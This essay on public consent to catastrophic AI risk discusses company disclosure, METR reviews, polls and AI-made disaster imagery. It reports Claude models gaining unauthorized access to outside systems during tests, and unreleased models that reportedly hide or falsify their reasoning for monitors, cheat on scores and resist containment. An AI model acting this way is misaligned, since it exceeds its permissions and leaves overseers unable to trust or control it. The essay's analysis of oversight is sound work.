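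*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two principles for deciding when a risk is acceptable. The collectivist principle permits a risk if the total benefit to everyone outweighs it. The individualist principle permits it only if each exposed person's own benefit outweighs their own risk. Hansson uses an example to argue against considering only total risks and benefits. Gas is leaking in a factory, and the only available repairman has a 90% chance of dying if he goes in. Venting the gas instead would expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk of death each, or ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman would minimize expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

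Extinction looks fair by comparison, since everyone runs the same risk, but the benefits differ. Suppose a new AI would raise a cancer patient's chance of living another ten years from 30% to 60%, and a healthy child's from 99.9% to 99.95%, but has a 2% chance of killing everyone first. Their actual chances with the AI are

patient: 0.98 × 60% = 58.8%

child: 0.98 × 99.95% ≈ 98.0%

The project raises the patient's chance of surviving ten years by almost 29 percentage points and lowers the child's by about two. If only ten-year survival matters, the individualist principle forbids the project because it leaves the child worse off. If everyone is in either the patient's or the child's position, the collectivist principle permits it once more than about 6% of people are in the patient's. Neither calculation includes future people, who would lose their chance to exist if the AI killed everyone.

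This method doesn't require the people affected to imagine the end of the world, and foreigners count as much as citizens. But whoever does the calculation has to decide how bad each outcome is, and a dissenter's refusal adds nothing once her interests have been counted.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that fairness limits the right to refuse, so solar geoengineering may go ahead over the objections of those who contributed most to the emissions behind the crisis. This has some appeal when a rich country blocks something that a country threatened by rising seas needs. It works less well for individuals, since a child born last year in a high-emitting country has caused almost none of the damage. And even if the argument justifies overriding a person's refusal, that person still hasn't consented.

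### When there is no second try

Levinson and Pozen describe four ways the law copes when consent works badly. One is to accept a weak form of consent, as when a click binds someone to a contract she has not read. Treating an election victory as permission to risk extinction would rely on similarly weak consent.

It can also stop asking for consent and use prohibitions or compulsory rules instead. Levinson and Pozen think the case for this is strongest where people value consent mainly as protection and it keeps failing to protect them. A legal limit on the risk of extinction would protect people directly. But someone would still have to choose the limit, and people have reason to want a say even if experts would choose better.

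A third approach is to improve the consent itself. European data law requires consent to be specific and informed, and lets people withdraw it at any time. Levinson and Pozen find that such rules do only modest good, partly because people often get too much information or the wrong kind.

They prefer to change the conditions that make one side so much weaker than the other, even if this limits individual choice somewhat. Workers who have to pay union fees lose a choice, but they gain the power to bargain together. Similarly, under a treaty on dangerous technology, each country would give up the freedom to go ahead alone and gain a say over whether the others do. This would move everyone up from the last row of the table.

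Granting permission in stages has a clear advantage when a risk is irreversible, because overseers can refuse the next stage after learning from the last. A legislature could set a limit on the total risk and subtract each stage's risk from it, so that the risk doesn't accumulate unnoticed. If the limit were 0.1% and each of the first five stages used 0.015%, about a quarter would be left. But all these figures are estimates, and developers would have a reason to keep their estimates low. Häggström would require developers to prove before each release that the risk is small.

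A right to withdraw matters only while withdrawal is possible, and it can become impossible long before the harm begins. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Individuals cannot opt out of dangers like geoengineering, because everyone shares the atmosphere, so the right has to belong to a group that can halt the project. Overseers also need to know when stopping will become impossible or dangerous in itself.

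Citizens' assemblies address a different weakness, the voters' lack of time to learn. Ireland chose 99 citizens at random in 2016 and had them hear evidence on abortion over several months. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted backed abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in May 2018, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's vote was a fair indication of what the public would accept, and philosophers of hypothetical consent rarely have such evidence. The referendum was still necessary because the assembly had no authority to decide for anyone.

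A random sample may also leave out the most determined dissenters. If 1% of a population would refuse a risk whatever the terms, the chance that an assembly of 99 includes none of them is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. It is easier to include foreigners. In 2021, organizers of a Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change, but governments were free to ignore their recommendations.

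## What do the overseers of advanced AI know, and has the public been asked?

A citizens' assembly on AI would need evidence, and in late 2026 a few companies own much of the best evidence. Some of what overseers don't know about advanced AI is in company files, which the companies could show them. Some is not yet known to anyone but might be discovered through research, and some may be beyond anyone's imagination. The sceptic's argument concerns only this last kind, so it matters how much of the present ignorance falls into it.

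### Inside Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the catastrophic risks of the models it had built by July. One of those risks is misalignment, meaning that an AI acts on goals its makers did not intend. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that the models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

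METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

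That last doubt affects how much an overseer can learn from the word "low". Suppose, with invented figures, that she begins with a 20% suspicion that the risk is high. Anthropic's methods would give the answer "low" 95% of the time if the risk is low, and 70% of the time if it is high. After reading "low", her suspicion should be

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

so she has learned very little. If the methods would miss a high risk only 5% of the time, her suspicion should fall to about 1%.

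If the July models were safe mainly because they could not do much harm, METR's reason for agreeing also weakens with each more capable model, and an overseer who accepted the risk of those models has not accepted the risk of their successors.

Jurkovic and his colleagues had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A senator who studied the public version carefully would therefore have overrated the monitoring, and trying harder to imagine the risks would not have corrected her mistake. This is a failure of disclosure, like the army's silence towards the Ratliffs, and Anthropic could fix it by showing her the examples.

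For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing beyond the redactions it had marked. Anthropic withheld more in November than the companies had in the spring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had much better access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publication might make the race more dangerous, which is a serious reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but officials can read secrets without publishing them.

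Publishing everything in November would not have settled the matter either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Granting permission in stages depends on knowing when a stage has ended, and here evaluators with unusual access could not say for certain whether one had.

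In May, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic for different reasons when it reviewed the company's previous report. It accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no", so a board that trusted the survey would have reached the right conclusion partly by luck.

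Sometimes the company does not know what is in its own files. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed some that it should have included. It found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so an overseer who had asked for a complete list in July would have received an honest answer that omitted it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

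METR's request helped bring that incident to light, but not everyone thinks METR is a real check. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has still published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because METR can only publish its findings, while bank supervisors have the backing of a government.

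### Employees who doubt their own models

By late November, concern had shifted to models the public had not seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes models far more powerful than those on sale. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. The sources said these models had been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies.

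Mills relies on two dozen anonymous sources rather than a survey of the two large companies, and gives no figure for "many". The employees may be more worried than the evidence warrants, or they may be the ones who understand it. Their account does not contradict METR's verdict of "low", because METR was judging the models of July and based its verdict on those models' limited abilities.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is correct, and it makes the problem of consent worse, because people who can decline to use a product have no way to decline a risk from a model they have never heard of.

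One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, an overseer could see all of a company's files and still be misinformed, because the models would already have misled the company.

Ajeya Cotra, who investigates such risks at METR, thinks the science is at an early stage. Writing for herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass it. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" the companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to be true or false. She would rather have outsiders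 investigate particular questions and publish enough evidence for readers to judge for themselves.

Her proposal would help with what the companies have not disclosed and, over time, with what nobody has yet found out. Neither kind of ignorance is a limit of imagination. The employees fear that a model will cheat to get a higher score, hide what it is doing, and become too capable for anyone to stop. That story is easy to describe, and an official can understand it without picturing how it ends. Officials may reach the limits of their imagination further on, if an AI has options that fit no human concept, as Conitzer suspects. But none of the gaps that METR, Mills and Cotra describe is of that kind, so the sceptic cannot use them as evidence for premise 3.

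### What the government has asked for

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only AI that surpasses people. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should check against. Officials could still learn a great deal from the audits if the auditors see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted in November.

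The day after the signing, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. METR's president told the senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Congress has not always received that information in a neutral form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reprints a critic's complaints about Anthropic. One is that the company wrote to Congress that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better. The configuration error was real, but senators would want to judge for themselves whether it explains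 the model's behaviour, and Anthropic made that judgment for them in its letter.

The same list includes Anthropic's remark, after the accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it hard to refuse a risk that its rivals accept. Nobody forces its board to keep competing, so the pressure is not coercion in the sense that would invalidate a patient's consent. But a board that thinks it has no alternative is not really deciding whether the risk is worth taking.

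The government can block a model, and has done so. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of one of its models at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order states it creates no licences.

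By early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Officials may have good reasons to withhold some of it, since a published test is easier to cheat on and details about dangerous abilities can help attackers. They could still say which risks they test for and what result would stop a release. Voters are supposed to be able to judge afterwards the permission their representatives gave, but without that information they cannot tell whether the officials acting for them are careful.

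### Has anyone asked the public?

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more people negative than positive about AI in each. One was a Quinnipiac poll from September, in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

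The people who answered these polls neither consented nor refused, because pollsters have no power to allow or forbid a model, and respondents know this. The questions also don't state the terms respondents would be accepting or rejecting. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may want a ban, or may want the same models two years later. Another respondent may worry about human survival but still think the risk worth taking for a cure for his daughter's illness, just as a frightened patient may consent to treatment.

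The polls do limit what an overseer can claim on the public's behalf. She might argue that people have given implied consent, because so many of them use chatbots. But someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has at most accepted the risks of that chatbot to herself, and when most people say that the technology is moving too fast, it is hard to presume that they accept its present speed. An overseer who wants to go ahead anyway needs some other justification. (These polls also cover only Americans, who are a small part of the population at risk.)

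The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in". Scientific consensus alone would therefore not be enough to lift the ban. But "buy-in" is vaguer than consent. The statement does not set a threshold, name a procedure, say which country's public has to agree, or require the public to understand the risk. A government could interpret it as requiring a referendum, or only a favorable poll after an advertising campaign.

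Anyone who puts the question to the public has to decide whether to mention extinction. Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

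A few headlines in a survey are a poor substitute for months of news coverage, which might still crowd out other subjects. But the result does remove one excuse for not telling people about the risk of extinction. It also shows that a few headlines can change how concerned people are, just as a short reminder changed the answers of Schubert's participants. Officials who want to know what people accept would therefore do better to ask them after they have heard evidence from several sides.

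Trippenbach and others argued in November 2025 that messages about extinction fail to mobilise people. They work in campaigning and policy, which gives them experience of what makes people act but also a professional interest in the answer. Hoes and Gilardi's result is compatible with their argument, since people can become more concerned without acting. But overseers need different things from a message than campaigners do. A description of extinction that informs voters without moving them fails as a campaign message, but it may still be adequate disclosure.

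The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the nearest thing to a public decision. Häggström had asked for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. AI was newly prominent, and the law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on it, but they talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. According to an analysis in Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups nevertheless did poorly, those favouring safety did well, and strong legislation became much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature. The new Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, can therefore claim some support for regulating AI. Hardly any candidate asked voters to accept or reject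 a particular risk of extinction, so Congress cannot claim that they did either.

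## Do AI-made images and simulations help or mislead?

A candidate who wanted voters to accept or refuse a particular risk of extinction would first have had to explain it, and she could have used AI to show it to them. AI-assisted visualization means images, stories, letters or simulated scenes made with AI to show people a possible future. If the sceptic is right that understanding a catastrophe requires imagining it, these tools might help people do so. They might also leave people confident in a wrong picture. Researchers have tested them mostly on floods.

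### Painting a flood onto a photograph

In 2021 Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, launched a website called This Climate Does Not Exist. A visitor types in an address, and the site adds a flood, wildfire smoke or smog to the Google Street View photograph of that place. In Mila's article about the launch, *This Climate Does Not Exist*, Tousignant writes that the site suggests trying a childhood home or a favourite holiday spot because people are attached to such places.

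The floods come from a system that Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues (2021) describe in *ClimateGAN*. It has two parts. The Masker marks every pixel of the photograph that would be under water, and the Painter fills the marked area with water that reflects the sky and the buildings. If x is the original photograph, w is the painted water, and m is 1 where the Masker put water and 0 elsewhere, the finished picture is

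w × m + x × (1 − m)

so each pixel comes either from the Painter or from the photograph.

The Masker was hard to train because hardly anyone photographs the same street from the same spot before and during a flood. Schmidt and his colleagues therefore built a virtual town of 1.5 square kilometres, flooded it with about a metre of water and collected some 20,000 images. They trained the Masker on these and on 5,540 photographs of real, dry streets, and the Painter on 1,200 photographs of real floods. They then showed people pairs of pictures, one by ClimateGAN and one by another program, and asked which looked more like an actual flood. People preferred ClimateGAN's pictures to those of all five other programs.

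A picture can look like an actual flood even if that street could never have one. ClimateGAN receives a photograph and nothing else, so it has no information about rainfall or how far away the river is, and it will flood a house on a hilltop as readily as one on the bank. The picture has no date. Users cannot choose the depth, because the researchers had no large collection of street scenes with measured heights. The picture also leaves out the probability. Suppose one house has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over thirty years their chances of at least one flood are

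1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

and the two pictures would look equally alarming.

Later tools supply some of the missing information. BetaNYC (2024), a civic technology group in New York, made FloodGen, which pairs pictures of ten neighbourhoods with a map of flood risk. Users can switch between no flooding, less than 0.4 inches of water, 0.4 to 12 inches, and more than 12 inches, though the last setting covers floods of very different severity. A logo marks each picture as AI-made, and BetaNYC warns that the pictures do not predict future events. GeoFlood Studio, from NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, shows the water's depth and speed. One of its scenes shows lower Manhattan in 2050 after a flood like Hurricane Sandy's, with a new flood wall intact. Viewers know the scene's date and conditions, but they would still need to know how likely such a storm is and whether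 the wall would hold.

An AI-made flood image can look realistic and still show water in the wrong place. Lütjens, Leshchinskiy and colleagues (2021) tested this with satellite images in *Physically-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Coastal Flood Visualization*. They divided the area where the generated and true floods overlapped by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1. A standard image generator scored 0.226, and in one example it put the whole scene under water. When they also gave the generator a map of the flood, it scored 0.553 and its pictures looked more realistic. They drew the maps for this test from photographs of real floods, so the higher score shows that the generator can follow a map but doesn't show whether anyone can predict that map. The program they used to find water in the pictures was also rather inaccurate.

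### More feeling, the same decisions

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans. In the first, 534 people read a call for climate action, either alone, with a simple drawing of a flooded city, or with a realistic picture of one. On seven-point scales, the realistic picture raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair by about one point compared with the text alone, and the drawing raised them by about 0.7. The realistic picture, but not the drawing, also made people feel that somebody was trying to limit their freedom.

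These reactions seem to have cancelled each other out. People's average willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate was 4.2 with the text alone, 4.6 with the drawing and 4.5 with the realistic picture. Neither increase was statistically significant, though the drawing's came close. In the second experiment, with 552 people and pictures of fires and hurricanes as well as floods, willingness did not differ significantly between the groups.

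The third experiment, with 1,494 people, used only realistic pictures and labelled some of them as AI-made. Bünzli and Eppler asked those who saw an unlabelled picture whether they thought it was a photograph.

| What people saw | Average willingness to make sacrifices |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| Picture they took for a photograph | 4.9 |
| Picture they suspected was AI-made, or were unsure about | 4.3 |
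| Picture with an AI label | 4.6 |

Both the suspicion and the label lowered trust in the sender by about 0.6 points. But people's own reactions to the picture determined whether they fell into the second or third row. Someone who already dislikes climate campaigns may be quicker to suspect a fake and less willing to pay more for petrol, so comparing those rows doesn't show that suspicion lowered willingness to pay. Combining the two rows gives a fairer comparison. About 500 people probably saw the unlabelled picture, and 148 of them took it for a photograph, which gives an overall average of about 4.5. That is below 4.8, so the unlabelled picture probably reduced willingness a little, whatever the reason.

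This result is a failure for a campaigner, but it is harder to interpret for someone seeking informed consent, because a person can fully understand a flood and still decline to pay higher fuel taxes. People may even have been right to feel pressured, since someone was trying to persuade them. Ratings of climate risk were high in every group, so the pictures could not have raised them much.

Letters did not change decisions either. For *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents two accounts of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. A third of the parents were assigned to read these as a dry report, a third as a letter with the same content from a stranger living in 2050, and a third as a letter with that content from their own child, which an AI wrote using the child's name, age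 and home town.

The stranger's letter increased empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points, and the child's letter increased it by 0.54. Support for a package of climate policies changed by at most 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. At the end, each parent could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who gave was three or four percentage points higher with the letters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The letters did not clearly make the future seem more vivid, though that was much of their purpose. The stranger's letter made the good future seem less likely by 0.42 points and the child's by 0.30, but neither clearly changed how likely the bad future seemed.

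The researchers had planned in advance to count only parents who opened both accounts, which left 1,654 of 2,422. Of these, 659 had the report, 515 the stranger's letter and 480 the child's. If the groups started out about the same size, roughly 82% finished the report but only about 60% finished the child's letter. Those who finished a letter may have been more interested in the climate to begin with, which would tend to make the letters look more effective than they were. That possibility makes the finding that the letters did not change policy support more convincing, and the finding that they increased empathy less so.

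Virtual reality surrounds the viewer, unlike a picture or a letter. Santoso, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual reality reduces climate indifference by making distant locations feel psychologically close*, studied 163 students on a course about virtual reality. Some wore a headset and virtually flew over an American place near their home or far from it, while others looked at still images. All of them heard a two-minute news report about a flood there. Among students shown a distant place, those who flew over it felt less indifferent and more frustrated about climate change than those who saw stills. They also rated climate risk higher, averaging 5.13 compared with 4.94, but that difference may have been due to chance. When near and distant places were combined, the averages were 5.05 for virtual reality and 5.03 for stills.

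The article has some errors. For example, it reports a large difference between the groups in how distant the places felt, but prints the same average for both. The headset showed every city dry, and only the news report mentioned the flood. The study was therefore more a test of whether seeing a place makes people care about it than of whether seeing a disaster helps them understand it.

| Experiment | Feeling | Perceived risk | Knowledge | Action |
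|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bünzli and Eppler | More fear and sadness, but also more resistance | High in every group | No test | No reliable gain in willingness, and one fall |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | More empathy | Good future seemed less likely | No test | No clear change in policy support or giving |
| Santoso and colleagues | Less indifference, for distant places | Almost no difference | No test | No test |

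The knowledge column matters most for informed consent, and it is empty. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research and finds that AI-made material can engage people and stir their feelings, but that evidence for deeper effects, such as more support for policies, is still limited.

### A danger with few photographs

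Floods are also an easy case. ClimateGAN could learn from 1,200 photographs of floods, and most viewers have seen real floods on the news, so they can tell roughly when a picture is wrong. Nobody has photographed a nuclear war between great powers. The closest precedents are Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and film-makers have had to imagine how a larger war would differ.

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports surveys of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. They felt less able to help prevent nuclear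 war, yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the public argument about the film probably caused some of the changes.

The lower estimates of survival were probably an improvement, since the film's closing caption said that a real attack would be worse. The change in people's estimates of the probability of nuclear war is harder to defend, because a drama about what happens when missiles land contains very little evidence about whether anyone will launch them.

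*Before and after The Day After* reports telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, which found that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear arms or nuclear war and that President Reagan gained some support. This gain may be partly because his secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film to defend the government's policy. The two studies are compatible, because someone can become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war without changing her mind about how to prevent one.

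Reagan watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, in October 1983. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons thought the film supported them. That disagreement is not a fault if a depiction is meant to inform people rather than recruit them. Reagan and the campaigners may have learned the same thing about what a nuclear attack would do to Kansas and still disagreed about deterrence.

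The film also left out what may be the worst effect of a nuclear war. A month later, *Science* published calculations that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill the ground for months. Carl Sagan, who worked on the calculations, described them in the discussion that ABC broadcast after the film. But a viewer who remembered every scene of the film itself would have had a vivid picture of burns and radiation sickness, and none of a failed harvest on another continent.

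A more recent simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, shows the decision to use nuclear weapons instead of the destruction they cause. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt developed it with Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The participant wears a headset and plays an American president who learns that missiles are on their way. The president has 15 minutes to choose between strikes that would kill from 5 to 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* by IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Kütt works. In late 2021 Weiner and Kütt tested the simulation on Princeton students and on policy professionals in Washington. Kütt said that most participants chose to escalate and hardly any held back, according to *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a press report reposted by ISPR, a society for research on virtual presence.

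The headset may not explain those choices. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, an article on a website about how people respond to mass suffering, describes experiments in which many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, and most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. The simulation offered three options, all of them strikes, though a participant could refuse them. A senator who spent 15 minutes in the headset would learn an important fact, how little time a president has, but not necessarily what happens to the 45 million.

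### How to tell whether a picture informs

Crying at a film and changing one's vote are poor signs of understanding, because a misleading film can cause both. Three tests would measure understanding better.

One way to test whether AI-made images and simulations help or mislead is to measure how accurately people judge a risk after seeing them. Researchers show some people the depiction and give others the same facts in plain words. Both groups estimate how likely the disaster is and how many people it would kill, and researchers check which group comes closer to the best available figures. This works for floods and dam failures, but not for a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows. Researchers would have to test depictions of familiar hazards instead and hope that the results carry over.

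Another test, which does not require knowing the true figures, is to change the facts and see whether people's answers change with them. Suppose half the participants learn that a dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the other half learn that it is 1 in 1,000. A month later, those who only read about the dam remember the chances as 1 in 50 and 1 in 200. Those who also saw a video of the valley flooding remember them as 1 in 10 and 1 in 12. The readers' figures are wrong but still differ fourfold. The viewers' figures are almost the same, so the video frightened both groups without helping them remember how much the risks differed.

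In a 2017 experiment that used only text, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on Iran would save 20,000 American troops. Scientific American reports that about 56% approved of the strike if it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% if it would kill two million. Approval fell by eight points when the number of deaths rose twentyfold, which is consistent with research on numbing. Researchers could repeat the experiment with AI-made scenes of both strikes. If the scenes widened the gap in approval, they would be helping people take account of the number of deaths. If they lowered approval of both strikes equally, they would be making people more reluctant but no more sensitive to scale.

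The remaining test of a simulation is to show officials an equally vivid one that supports the opposite conclusion. One official could walk through a simulated city after an AI catastrophe and then a simulated hospital where AI has cured her mother's disease, while others see the two scenes in reverse order. If each official agrees with whichever scene she saw last, the simulations have not helped her form a stable judgement.

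None of the three climate experiments ran any of these tests in full. Bünzli and Eppler varied how realistic a picture was but kept the disaster the same, so they could not tell whether people's judgments changed with the facts. Santoso and her colleagues measured risk with an index that mixed concern, likelihood and severity. Powdthavee and his colleagues came closest, because every parent read about a good future and a bad one and rated how likely each was. But they had no correct answer to compare the ratings with, and parents read both accounts before rating either, so we can't tell whether the second account undid the effect of the first. Schofield and Pavelchak asked about the probability of nuclear war before and after a film, but no one knew the correct probability in 1983 either.

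Labels provide a partial version of the second test. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2025) reports four studies of environmental appeals in which telling people that an appeal used AI made them see climate change as less of a risk and give less support. This reaction may be partly reasonable. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence that the street flooded, but an AI-made image is not, so people who learn that an image was made by AI should stop treating it as evidence. They are mistaken, though, if they then think the danger is smaller than they would have thought with no picture at all, because how an image was made has no bearing on the climate.

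Anyone asking for consent has to disclose what might change the answer, including that an image is AI-made. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, by Li and Lu (2026), suggests that giving a reason helps. In their experiment with 1,171 people, AI-made news images lowered trust however the news organization disclosed them, but people were more forgiving when it said it wanted to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. An official showing an unprecedented catastrophe has an even better reason to use such an image, since no photograph of the event can exist.

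### Choosing what to show

GeoFlood Studio's Manhattan scene shows the flood wall intact. A campaigner would presumably rather show it broken, and a property developer might prefer to show the same streets dry. All three pictures could be accurate and physically possible. Whoever chooses among them influences the viewer a good deal, partly because a disaster that people can easily picture may seem more likely. Each added detail also makes a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable.

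AI makes this problem worse, because a campaigner can generate a hundred scenes in an afternoon and publish the most frightening one. It also makes the problem easier to fix, since the campaigner could publish all hundred. But even a fair selection can miss a rare disaster. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a program draws twenty futures at random, the chance that none of them shows the disaster is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. An overseer who saw only those futures would learn nothing about the disaster. It would be better to show her the probability separately, perhaps as one marked dot among a thousand, and then several versions of the disaster, telling her that each one assumes it has happened.

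Each AI-made image or simulation will contain details that nobody knows to be true. A blog post from the European Geosciences Union (EGU, 2025) discusses a convincing AI-made satellite image of a tropical cyclone with a clear eye over continental Europe, where such a storm cannot exist. A meteorologist would notice the error, but most other people would not. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) found that people believed false headlines more when a realistic image accompanied them. It also found some preliminary evidence that asking people to rate the image's properties reduced this effect, so it might help an overseer to list what looks wrong in an image before she considers what it means.

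No photographs exist of an unprecedented catastrophe, so even experts cannot check a generated image against one. Image generators rely on the pictures they were trained on, many of which come from films or imitate them. *How does GenAI see climate change?*, a set of studies by scientists and journalists, warns that generative AI may reinforce stereotyped or inaccurate images even of climate change, which people have photographed for decades. A generator asked to show the atmosphere igniting would probably produce an enormous orange fire, which would get the physics wrong in the same way as the picture most people would imagine on their own.

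An image generator asked for an AI catastrophe might well produce something like *The Terminator* (1984), with metal skeletons walking through ruins. The employees who spoke to Axios were worried about models that hide their reasoning and become too capable to control. If that happened, a data centre would look the same as on any other day. An official who has learned to associate the danger with robots could visit the building, see rows of servers and go home reassured. A diagram showing who can switch the system off, and how long that would take, would be more useful to her than any scene. And if Conitzer is right that some outcomes fit no human concept, no picture can depict them accurately.

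### When an AI depicts the risks of AI

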